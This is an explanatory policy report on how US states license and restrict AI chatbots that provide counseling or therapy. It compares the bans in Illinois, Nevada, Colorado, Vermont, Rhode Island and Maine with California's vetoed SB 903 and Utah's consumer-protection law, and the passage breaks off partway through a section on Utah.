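# Regulating AI Systems That Deliver Counseling and Therapy: Licensing Boards, State Laws and Oversight

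## Licensing boards and the AI systems people use for counseling

In the United States, the states decide who may practice psychotherapy, mostly through licensing boards that admit people to a profession, set its rules and discipline its members. Legislatures created these boards for human practitioners. Software can now hold a long conversation about grief, panic or a failing marriage, and a person who did the same for paying strangers would often need a license. Boards and legislatures therefore have to decide whether the software is practicing a profession and, if it is, what to do about it.

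States have not settled on one approach. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026, but Colorado's law is much narrower than a ban. California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 903, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. The governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

### How a board works

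Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt who studies licensing boards, described them to Freakonomics as "ostensibly part of the state," with most members coming from the profession they regulate. The California Board of Psychology is fairly balanced, with five psychologists and four public members. The governor appoints seven of the nine, and legislative leaders appoint the other two. Fees from applicants and license holders pay for all of the board's work. Washington State's psychology board has a larger professional majority, with nine psychologists and two public members, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Psychology, Examining Board of*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes much licensing, says there are more than 1,700 licensing boards nationwide and estimates that statutes give active license holders the majority on roughly 85 percent of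 them.

Members of a profession know how to judge a colleague's work, but they also earn more when fewer people are allowed to practice. *The Power of Licensing Boards*, from the Institute for Justice, recounts how the Supreme Court addressed this conflict of interest in a 2015 case about dentists. The Court held that a board of market participants may face antitrust liability unless the state actively supervises it. Chatbots that cost little or nothing also compete with therapists, so any decision a board of therapists makes about them will raise the same concern.

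A board has only the powers that a statute gives it. Legislatures usually justify those statutes by the danger to clients. California's statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 2900-2918* (2005), declared that the practice of psychology "affects the public health, safety, and welfare". Boards' powers fall into four types.

Licensing boards are best known for deciding who may practice. To become a psychologist in California, a person needs a qualifying doctorate and at least 3,000 hours of supervised work, and must pass a national exam and a state exam on law and ethics. Boards also write rules for the people they license. The Oregon Board of Psychology, for instance, requires 40 hours of continuing education, at least four of them in professional ethics. Boards enforce their rules by investigating complaints from clients, and they can suspend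 or revoke the license of someone who fell below the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent professional would give.

The remaining tool, action against unlicensed practice, is the only one that boards can use against people outside the profession. Indiana's legislature gave its psychology board all four tools in a single statute, and in the text on Counsel Stack the board may hold hearings on individuals "licensed or not licensed". The sanctions are often modest. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists citations with fines of up to $5,000, and orders to stop advertising and disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. The legislature plainly had in mind someone with an office and a phone line. California's psychology board can also refer a case to the district attorney for prosecution. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology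 Boards (ASPPB) offers legislatures a model act under which a court can permanently bar a corporation from practicing psychology, a remedy that fits a software company better.

The most relevant professions here are psychiatrists, psychologists, counselors, social workers, and marriage and family therapists. Psychiatrists are physicians and answer to the state medical board, while each of the other four usually has its own board. Colorado has separate boards for those four, another for addiction counselors, and one for "unlicensed psychotherapists", people who register with the state without holding a license. In California, however, a single Board of Behavioral Sciences covers counselors, clinical social workers and family therapists. All of these professions do talk therapy, so their scopes of practice, the services that each license allows, overlap heavily.

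### Reserving a name and reserving an activity

Title protection in a licensing law reserves a name, such as "psychologist", for license holders but leaves the activity open to anyone. A practice act bars unlicensed people from the activity itself, whatever title they use.

California combines a practice act and title protection in one sentence. Under the current text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, nobody without a license may "engage in the practice of psychology, or represent themselves to be a psychologist". New York also has both, and the New York State Education Department dates the state's present restriction on practice to September 1, 2003.

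Colorado applies only title protection to ministers. Under the exemptions in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 12-245-217*, they may counsel parishioners without a license but may not publicly claim to be psychologists, licensed professional counselors or any of a list of similar professionals. Life coaches are also exempt until their coaching becomes psychotherapy, at which point the practice act applies to them.

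Until recently, California's rules on professional titles explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that passed themselves off as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). AB 489 extended those rules to AI when it took effect on January 1, 2026. A company now breaks the law if its AI system, or the advertising for it, uses words that imply a licensed human is giving the advice, and each use counts as a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology announced in its *Legislative Advisory* that it would treat AI that presents itself as a license holder as unlicensed practice.

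That rule still covers only names, so a chatbot that truthfully introduces itself as software could spend an hour taking a user through exercises for depression without breaking it. SB 903 would have covered the activity as well, by barring anyone who provides psychotherapy from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients unless a license holder reviewed and approved them or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the system for that use.

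### What counts as psychotherapy

A practice act covers only the activities that fall within its definition of the practice. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 12-245-202* (Public.Law) defines psychotherapy as "treatment, diagnosis, testing, assessment, or counseling in a professional relationship" that helps people relieve mental disorders, understand their motives, resolve emotional conflicts or change behavior that gets in their way. Under the statute, psychotherapy ordinarily follows a planned procedure over time.

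That definition of therapy depends on the speaker's purpose and relationship to the listener, not on particular words. A therapist talks in order to treat someone they have taken on as a client. It would be hard to define therapy by its words, because priests, sisters and bartenders also ask questions that psychologists ask, such as "How long have you felt like this?" A legislature that required a license for that question would have to license bartenders too.

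Both tests are hard to apply to a chatbot. Its maker may disclaim any intention to treat anyone while the user comes only for treatment, and Colorado's definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The relationship test is harder still. Colorado defines a "professional relationship" as an interaction that a license holder, or someone with a lesser state credential, deliberately plans or directs toward specific objectives. Read literally, this definition means that a chatbot with no such person behind it cannot have a professional relationship, and so cannot practice psychotherapy, however much it talks like a therapist. A court might well resist that reading, since it would also exempt a human impostor who has no credential. But the legislature added that courts should read the definition "in its narrowest sense" and apply it only to persons who clearly fall within it, which makes it harder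 to extend to software.

California's wording gives a board more room to act. Psychotherapy there also requires a professional relationship, according to Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 2903*. But the license requirement covers the wider "practice of psychology", which includes offering the public any service that applies psychological principles to understanding or influencing behavior. A board could argue that the company behind a chatbot offers such a service, though the argument might not succeed.

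### Four kinds of system

Clinicians use some AI systems to transcribe sessions, write up notes, book appointments and draft treatment plans, with a license holder mediating between the system and the client. Therapy chatbots are built or sold by companies to treat mental-health problems through conversation. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, have many uses, and the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who authored SB 903, cites a Harvard Business Review report that ranks therapy and companionship among the most popular. Companion chatbots play a character or keep up a relationship with the user. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) opens with one such character, named "Psychologist", whose self-description lists expertise in empathy and active listening.

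The four kinds of system can overlap. SB 903 defines a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users could easily fit that definition. Still, the four kinds differ in how far a board can regulate them.

| Kind of system | Admission | Rules and discipline | Action against unlicensed practice |
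|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for clinicians | No | Yes, through the license holder who uses them | Seldom relevant |
| Therapy chatbots | No | Only where a license holder deploys or supervises one | Strongest case, because the seller offers treatment |
| General-purpose chatbots | No | Only where a license holder uses one at work | Weak, because the seller offers no treatment |
| Companion chatbots | No | Hardly ever | Good where a character claims a protected title, otherwise weak |

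Boards cannot license AI systems because the requirements for a license assume a human applicant. The Medical Board of California's staff-written *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in California, and that AI may not.

Rules and discipline work well for the AI tools that clinicians use, because the board already has authority over the clinician. The same medical board staff note that physicians may use AI so long as they meet the standard of care. California's psychology board warns that psychologists who fail to check AI output may face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) is more detailed. It allows therapists to use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and mood tracking if they take responsibility for reviewing the output. Therapists must get the client's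 written consent before AI records or transcribes a session, and they must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. They may not let AI conduct therapy unless they take part live.

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences received "a few" complaints about AI in the year before August 2026, and the three that its staff described all concerned license holders' use of it. One therapist used AI to write notes after the client had declined to consent, one accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and one let AI guide the conversation during a session. These complaints are a tiny share of the roughly 3,000 that the board handles each year, by its staff's calculation. Chatbots may seldom harm people in ways they would report, but it seems at least as likely that users do not think of complaining to a licensing board about an app.

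When no licensed therapist is involved, boards can act only against unlicensed practice. The easiest targets are companion characters with professional titles, and Pennsylvania has already sued over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). Whether boards can act against therapy chatbots depends on the state's practice act. Colorado's bill as introduced would have made it unlawful for anyone but a regulated professional to offer psychotherapy to the public, according to BillTrack50's (2026) summary, but the enacted version lacks that clause. Outside its rules for therapists, the law only bans claims that an AI system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a therapist's services, or that its users have something like therapist-client confidentiality. Self-help and wellness tools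 are exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and carry a clear notice that they are no substitute for clinical care. A company can therefore still offer a chatbot for emotional support if it describes the product carefully.

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest for licensing boards to regulate. They claim no professional title, their makers offer no treatment, and a legislature that wanted a board to act would have to say which one. SB 903 gave jurisdiction to the "appropriate" board. Staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences wrote that if a chatbot provides therapy without naming a profession, the violation might fall under the medical board, the psychology board, the nursing board or their own. They had asked the bill author's office in May to fix this, and in August they marked the concern as unaddressed.

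### Four positions and what divides them

Proposals for regulating AI counseling fall into four groups. The first would reserve therapy for licensed people, so that AI may assist a professional but, as Senator Steve Padilla said in a release from his office, "cannot be the professional itself." Illinois wrote this into law in August 2025. The second would allow the systems under consumer-protection rules, such as the disclosure and crisis-referral duties that Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, found in twelve companion-chatbot laws across eleven states. The third would have a public body approve or license the system itself, much as the FDA reviews medical devices, a category that includes software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The fourth and most radical would stop requiring licenses for talk, whether by a person or a machine. Bills mix these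 approaches. SB 903 mainly followed the first, but its exception for FDA-cleared systems came from the third.

One constitutional question is whether a state may require a license for conversation at all. If courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, many practice acts would be at risk, along with the new AI statutes. The boards' record also matters, because they have faced new technology before, in counseling by telephone and internet, and new competitors, in long fights over scope of practice. A fair question is whether they protected clients or practitioners' incomes in those cases.

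Other questions are whether the systems help, whom they hurt, and what help their users would otherwise have had. Padilla's office says nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental-health providers, so for many the alternative may be nobody. It is also uncertain whether boards with $5,000 fines can change what a large software company does. Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when a conversation ends badly. Colorado's legislature protected therapists from liability for defects the developer caused and left the developer to consumer-protection law. SB 903's drafters made the therapist responsible for using AI in a clinically appropriate way, and made an employer that requires or authorizes the tool responsible for deploying it lawfully.

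## The case for reserving therapy to licensed people

Supporters of a ban on AI therapy base their case on the reason states license therapists. Clients usually can't judge a therapist's skill, especially when they are desperate, so the state assesses some of it before the first session. A chatbot can reach the same clients without anyone having assessed it. Mario Treto, Jr. heads the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses that state's therapists. In IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), Treto contrasted "real, qualified professionals" with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet".

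### What a license carries

Kristen Farnham, an executive at Spurwink, a Maine mental-health provider that helped draft the state's bill, argued in a newspaper op-ed for reserving therapy to licensed people, beginning with their training. A clinical professional counselor in Maine needs a master's or doctoral degree and then 3,000 hours of supervised work over at least two years. No chatbot has met these requirements, and Farnham sees no sense in waiving them for software while holding people to them.

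This argument is more about consistency than safety. States require training hours as a rough measure of competence because they cannot sit in on every session. They could test software more directly, since a tester can run thousands of conversations with the same system before any client uses it. Farnham partly concedes this, and would welcome "a reexamination" once the technology is trained in evidence-based clinical models and has rigorous human oversight. That makes this version of the case provisional, but the Illinois act has no expiry date or review clause to prompt a reexamination. Vermont's legislature did at least order its AI advisory council to report on the subject by January 15, 2027.

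The argument from duty is stronger, because no amount of clinical training data would answer it. Farnham wrote that a clinician's code of ethics puts the client's interests first, while companies design chatbots to keep users engaged by building an emotional bond. A good therapist works toward ending treatment, but a company that earns money from attention has reason to prolong it. Therapists who charge by the session face a similar temptation, which is one reason they have a code of ethics and a board to enforce it.

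Confidentiality is a weaker ground for a ban. Illinois protects communications between a client and a licensed professional, and that protection doesn't cover what a user types into an app. But a legislature could impose a duty of confidentiality on software companies without changing who may practice.

Licensing also makes therapists answerable for their mistakes. A board can end a therapist's career, which gives the therapist a personal reason to be careful. Illinois law requires a therapist who uses AI to keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's bill, testified that therapeutic decisions and interactions with clients depend on a professional's "training, experience, judgment, and ethical decision making", according to the Sun Journal.

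Supporters also argue that human connection is part of what helps clients heal. Farnham said chatbots miss cues that clinicians read, including facial expressions, meaningful pauses and family members in the room. Seven Days reported that Vermont lawmakers and advocates worried that platforms built to mimic empathy would blur legal and ethical boundaries. Trials can test how much client outcomes suffer without a human in the room.

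In the Illinois release, IDFPR also listed "protecting the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among the law's benefits, alongside protecting patients. Critics who suspect that licensing protects providers' incomes can cite this statement, though it doesn't make the safety arguments wrong.

Not all professional groups go as far as supporting a ban. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) supported the Illinois bill, but the American Psychological Association took a narrower position in early 2025, when it urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. A company could resolve that complaint by no longer presenting its chatbot as a therapist. Family Service of Rhode Island, one of the providers that backed Rhode Island's bill, worried mainly that clinicians would rely too heavily on AI and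 that clients would not know about it, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). Rules for clinicians would address both concerns without banning products.

Nevada already has a ban, but social workers there still want to use AI tools. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada* tells members that licensed humans must perform therapy, assessment and diagnosis, but that they may use AI to assist with these tasks. That reading is generous, because the sentence it quotes from the statute forbids a provider to use AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient, which seems to cover an AI assistant that helps with an assessment.

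### The Illinois act

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about therapy chatbots that gave harmful advice, according to Mondaq's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*. It took effect when the governor signed it on August 1, 2025. The act has two main rules, one for everybody and one for clinicians.

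The Illinois act bars any individual, corporation or entity from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Colorado's definition is hard to apply to a chatbot because it requires a professional relationship. The Illinois definition has no such requirement, so a company that offers therapy without a licensed professional violates the act and cannot use the lack of a professional as a defense.

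The list of licensed professionals covers psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, some addiction counselors, music therapists and psychiatric nurses. It also includes any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The drafters presumably meant to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI. Read literally, the exception also removes psychiatrists from the list of people who may offer therapy. A court would surely avoid that result, but the mistake suggests that the bill was written quickly.

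The rule for clinicians forbids them to let AI do four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that the clinician has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the ban on generating treatment plans has an exception for work that the clinician checks. A therapist may therefore have AI draft a treatment plan and then approve it, but may not have AI talk a client through a breathing exercise, even if the therapist is sitting beside the client. "Therapeutic communication" is a broad term that includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, if the exchange happens in a clinical or professional setting.

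Clinicians may use AI for two kinds of support. Administrative support covers scheduling, reminders, billing and routine messages. Supplementary support covers keeping records and therapy notes, finding referrals, and analyzing anonymized data for signs of progress. The act describes administrative support as tasks "that do not involve communication" but lists appointment reminders as an example, even though a reminder is a communication. Colorado and Rhode Island borrowed the definition and fixed this by changing the wording to "therapeutic communication".

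A clinician who records or transcribes a session and uses AI on the result must tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and must get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. A therapist who types up a session from memory and asks AI to tidy the notes needs no consent under this provision, although the AI system receives much the same private information.

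The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy. Self-help is the only exemption software can realistically use, because the act describes religious counseling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction.

IDFPR may investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not specify whether violations are counted per product, per user or per conversation. For a company with thousands of users in the state, the total penalty would depend much more on how violations are counted than on the $10,000 maximum.

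### Six states compared

Nevada acted before Illinois. Its governor signed AB 406 on June 5, 2025, and the law took effect on July 1, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Maine, Vermont, Rhode Island and Colorado followed in 2026. Tennessee's 2026 law bars only AI systems that pose as qualified professionals, and California's governor vetoed SB 903, so neither state is in the table.

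| State | What the law bans | Whom it binds | Exceptions include | Penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Offering AI for work that would be professional mental-health care if a person did it; claiming AI can provide such care; clinicians' use of AI in direct care | AI providers; clinicians | Tools that assist clinicians | Up to $15,000 per violation; discipline | State health division; licensing authorities | July 1, 2025 |
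| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; four uses of AI by clinicians | Everyone; clinicians | Religious counseling, peer support, self-help | Up to $10,000 per violation | IDFPR | August 1, 2025 |
| Vermont | Offering mental-health services that no mental-health professional provides | Companies; clinicians | Research; FDA-authorized products that a professional prescribes or recommends | Consumer-protection remedies; discipline | Attorney general, private plaintiffs, licensing authorities | June 17, 2026 |
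| Rhode Island | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; three uses of AI by clinicians | Everyone; clinicians | As in Illinois, plus FDA-cleared tools and research | None stated for the ban itself | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | June 22, 2026 |
| Maine | Offering therapy that no licensed professional provides; three uses of AI by clinicians | Everyone; clinicians | Research; some federally authorized systems | Unfair-trade remedies; discipline | Attorney general, licensing boards | July 29, 2026 |
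| Colorado | Therapeutic conversation by AI without the clinician live; unreviewed plans; claims that AI provides psychotherapy | Clinicians; for claims, everyone | Self-help and wellness tools, training, research | Consumer-protection remedies; discipline | Attorney general, licensing boards | August 12, 2026 |

Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) took effect "upon passage", which Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates to June 22, 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) and Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) mistakenly give a start date of January 2027. A separate act on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in the same month, starts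 on January 1, 2027. For Maine, the tracker kept by the law firm Orrick gives July 14, but the Maine Legislature sets July 29 as the general date for the session's nonemergency laws.

Nevada's test is the neatest of the six. As Orrick summarizes it, the ban covers a system whose service would be professional mental-health care "if provided by a natural person". This avoids the question of whether software can practice a profession, since a regulator only has to imagine a human doing the same thing. An earlier version of the bill, the Nevada Legislature's *AB406 R1*, let the state health division investigate and sue for penalties. It also required the division to publish best practices for people who turn to AI for relief from a mental-health condition, so the drafters evidently expected Nevadans to keep doing this.

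Vermont reserves therapy to humans, but not only to license holders. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes peer support providers and "nonlicensed or noncertified" psychotherapists among the mental-health professionals who may provide services. Arguments about human connection and personal responsibility support this rule better than arguments about degrees and supervised hours do. The act also defines mental-health services as those delivered through therapeutic communications *and* therapeutic decisions, and a therapeutic decision is the "final clinical determination" on diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot company could argue that its product falls outside this definition because it only communicates with users and never makes such decisions.

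Rhode Island's ban sets no fine for a company that offers AI therapy. The chapter containing the ban does set penalties for breaches of confidentiality, and it lets the Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigate any violation and write rules.

Under Maine's law, offering unlicensed therapy violates the state's existing Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the existing licensing boards discipline clinicians who misuse AI, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Each board must also adopt rules to implement the requirements, subject to legislative approval. The law preserves clients' right to sue over harm from a clinician's AI.

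### Colorado's rule on live participation

Colorado's HB26-1195 passed the Senate 33 to 2 and the House 64 to 0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). The bill uses much of the Illinois law's vocabulary but replaces its outright ban on AI conversation with a live-participation rule, which requires "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the clinician, the system and the client. It defines "synchronous" as requiring active participation by both client and clinician, and expressly excludes reviewing a conversation afterwards.

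Suppose a client dreads confronting an abusive father. In Colorado, the therapist could have an AI system play the father during a session, stop it when the client freezes, and discuss what happened. The therapist could not let the client practice with the same system alone at midnight and read the transcript in the morning. In Illinois, even the supervised session would probably break the law, because the system would be interacting directly with a client as part of treatment.

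The rule's main benefit is that a trained person is on hand when a conversation goes wrong. But if every hour of AI conversation takes an hour of a therapist's time, the software loses most of its appeal, because it cannot make therapy cheaper or more plentiful. Digital Health Insights reports that 47 percent of Americans live in areas short of mental-health workers. How much the therapist must do is less clear. A therapist who follows four chats at once and types into each every few minutes might claim to be participating actively in all of them, and licensing boards will have to decide whether that is enough.

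The other states settled the same question differently. Vermont lets clinicians use AI tools if they review and approve any mental-health services, but doesn't specify when they must do so. Rhode Island bars AI from therapeutic communication with a client "without an established relationship" in which the clinician has agreed to treat the client and the client has consented. This suggests that AI may talk with the client once that relationship exists, while the clinician provides "reasonable therapeutic oversight". If so, Rhode Island's law is less strict than Colorado's. The head of Tides Family Services, a provider that supported the bill, praised it for limiting AI "from engaging in therapeutic communication", but may have been referring to an earlier draft.

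Colorado also has a way around its live rule, an exemption for wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat disorders. The exemption covers clinicians who use or recommend such a tool for "therapeutic homework", journaling, mood monitoring or safety planning, which usually means preparing a client for a suicidal crisis. But therapists assign homework as part of treatment. Under the statute, a board could conclude either that the therapist does the treating and the tool only helps, or that a chatbot coaching a depressed client through exercises is treating depression.

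Two smaller provisions are better for clients than Illinois's law. A therapist may not turn a client away for refusing to let AI record or transcribe sessions, and must explain the limits on AI in writing at first contact.

### Does Colorado exempt a device that the FDA cleared to treat a disorder?

Colorado's act exempts technology that the FDA has authorized, approved or cleared, or against which it has chosen not to enforce its rules. Federal review alone would not exempt an AI therapist, though, because the act adds two conditions. One is that the technology "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders".

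A device that the FDA cleared to treat depression does not qualify, because it treats a mental-health disorder. Products that have proved more to the FDA are therefore less likely to qualify. The legislature's official summary states the same condition before listing both the wellness tools and the FDA-regulated ones, so the wording appears deliberate.

The literal reading is probably right, even if some legislators thought they were voting for something broader. It leaves few products exempt, since the FDA regulates software as a medical device largely because it is intended to diagnose or treat. Courts dislike readings that make a clause pointless, but the exemption would still cover some low-risk software that helps people manage a condition. The FDA declines to enforce its rules against that software, and the exemption names that category.

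A Colorado clinician who wants to use an FDA-cleared treatment chatbot must therefore take part live, as with any other chatbot. Some other states have looser rules for such devices. Rhode Island exempts every AI tool that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Vermont allows one if a mental-health professional prescribes or recommends it. Maine, by Orrick's account, exempts interventions authorized by the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Illinois has no such exemption.

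### Objections to the wording

Illinois's exemption for self-help is circular. It protects materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but the act defines therapy to include any service that improves mental health, and nearly all self-help promises that. A meditation app that advertises better mental health is arguably purporting to offer therapy. In its *Testimony on 26-S 2197* (2026), the ACLU of Rhode Island raised this problem with Rhode Island's bill, which had copied the Illinois definition. The group favored the bill's consent rules but pointed out that sports, exercise and games can also claim to improve mental health, and it saw a First Amendment problem in restricting self-help information. Rhode Island's legislature then struck the word "improve", which remains in the Illinois act.

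Defenders of the Illinois text can point to its purpose clause, which promises to respect "individual choice" and community support. They can also fairly say that no regulator will pursue a yoga studio, but relying on regulators' restraint leaves companies guessing which products they will pursue.

Striking "improve" narrows the law but doesn't remove the difficulty. If the law covers only apps that offer to "treat", an app that offers to help with stress is legal and an identical app that offers to treat an anxiety disorder is not. Companies could then avoid the ban through careful wording, as they can in Colorado. Supporters reply that the wording affects what people do. Representative Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor of Colorado's act, said in Colorado House Democrats' *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* (2026) that patients mistake chatbots for "legitimate therapy".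 A person who believes they are already in treatment may stop looking for it. This is a good argument, but it supports a law against misleading claims at least as well as a ban on the service.

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states is the hardest part of the Illinois act to defend as written. The act permits AI to prepare therapy notes, but a system that concludes from a transcript that the client seemed anxious has arguably detected a mental state. The ban could also cover a program that scans clients' messages between sessions and alerts the therapist to signs of suicidal thinking, a tool most people would want a therapist to have. The act doesn't define "detect" or "mental states".

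A supporter might reply that reading the client is the core of the therapist's job, and that a machine's confident guess about a face or a voice could displace the therapist's judgment. That would justify requiring the therapist to check the guess, as the act does for treatment plans, but not forbidding it. Later states seem to have recognized this. The limits on clinicians in Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont include no ban on detecting emotions, and neither does Orrick's summary of Maine's. Colorado expressly allows mood rating scales and symptom tracking.

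The most serious objection is that these laws largely miss the chatbots that prompted them. Farnham's main example of harm was the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had spent many hours talking with ChatGPT about suicide. Colorado's sponsors cited lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. But a ban on offering therapy hardly affects general-purpose chatbots, because their makers don't offer therapy. Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said the bill would keep "chatbots, such as ChatGPT" from replacing therapists. The bill can stop a clinic from replacing therapists with a chatbot, but it can't stop a person at home from using one instead of seeing a therapist.

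About 16 percent of people have used a consumer AI tool to look for information about their mental health, including more than a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, according to Digital Health Insights. A ban on AI therapy may remove the products built for it and leave users with general-purpose chatbots. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes a related complaint, that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment too early. That depends on whether the purpose-built products are safe and effective. But even if they were all useless, banning them would do little for someone confiding in ChatGPT.

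Supporters can reply that a therapy law need not do everything because a state can add other protections, as Rhode Island has. Its companion-chatbot act requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day. The act's definition, like the one in California's SB 903, may cover some general-purpose chatbots, though in Rhode Island only those that ask users unprompted questions about their emotions. Maine's legislature passed its therapy ban in the same session that it considered a bill to restrict children's access to humanlike chatbots and AI companions, but that bill died when the legislature adjourned.

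## The case for allowing the systems under consumer-protection rules

Supporters of a second approach argue that people already confide in ChatGPT at home and will keep using chatbots this way whatever a licensing board decides. They want the law to allow these conversations but require companies to be honest with users, protect what users type and provide help for anyone in danger.

Even legislators who want tighter limits accept that people take mental-health problems to chatbots partly because the care system is strained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of California's bill to restrict AI therapy, attributes this use to both an "overburdened mental health care system" and the spread of AI tools.

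Mia Bonta, the California legislator who wrote AB 489, argued in a release that the law would protect consumers, "particularly children and the elderly," by making it clear when they are talking to a chatbot and not to someone on their care team (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2025). That argument requires banning only chatbots that pose as members of a care team. Bonta also wrote AB 1979, which reserves clinical work in California's clinics for license holders, so a legislator can take this position on companies and a stricter one on clinics.

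AI companies want looser regulation. In late September 2026, their executives met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### What Utah requires

Utah has gone furthest with this approach. In 2024 its legislature required all AI chatbots to disclose up front that they are AI. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore later decided that this was too broad and sponsored a bill that limited the requirement to "high risk" conversations, such as those about money, law, medicine or mental health (Route Fifty, *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*, 2025). Governor Cox signed that bill in late March 2025, along with HB 452, a separate law on mental-health chatbots (Gluck, *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). HB 452 took effect on May 7,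 2025.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a product only if it meets two conditions. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier must represent that the product can provide therapy or help manage or treat a mental-health condition, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. Because of that last phrase, a company cannot escape the law by wording its advertising carefully, as it might in Colorado. The phrase may also bring in some general-purpose chatbots, since many reasonable people seem to believe that ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety. The law leaves out products that only deliver scripted output, such as guided meditations, and tools that only match people with human therapists.

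The supplier of a covered chatbot has three sets of duties. First, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user can reach its features, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. Because each visit restarts the seven-day count, someone who talks to the chatbot every night would see the notice only on the first night unless they asked. That person probably needs the reminder more than an occasional visitor does.

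Second, the supplier may not sell users' health information or messages, or share them with third parties. It may, however, pass health information to a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at the user's request, and to contractors that need it to make the chatbot work. These contractors must follow federal health-privacy rules as if they worked for a hospital. The law does not stop a supplier from training its own models on users' messages.

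The third set of duties concerns advertising. A chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise or to tailor the pitch, but it may use them to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. A company could therefore offer its premium plan when a user seems most distressed, provided that every user gets the same offer.

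Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces these duties, with the attorney general as its lawyer. The division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or sue for an injunction and the return of money the company received through the violation. A company that breaks a resulting order faces a penalty of up to $5,000 each time. The chapter gives users no right to sue.

This list does not include crisis help, which supporters of the approach usually treat as one of the three essentials. HB 452 mentions crisis help only in a voluntary part of the law.

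### The filed safety policy

The voluntary part is in the state's licensing code. HB 452 does not declare it lawful for a chatbot to do a therapist's work, and the legislature added that it did not mean to "recognize a mental health chatbot as a licensed mental health therapist." The licensing authorities can still bring a case for unlicensed practice, but the supplier can defeat it with an affirmative defense by proving that it met certain conditions.

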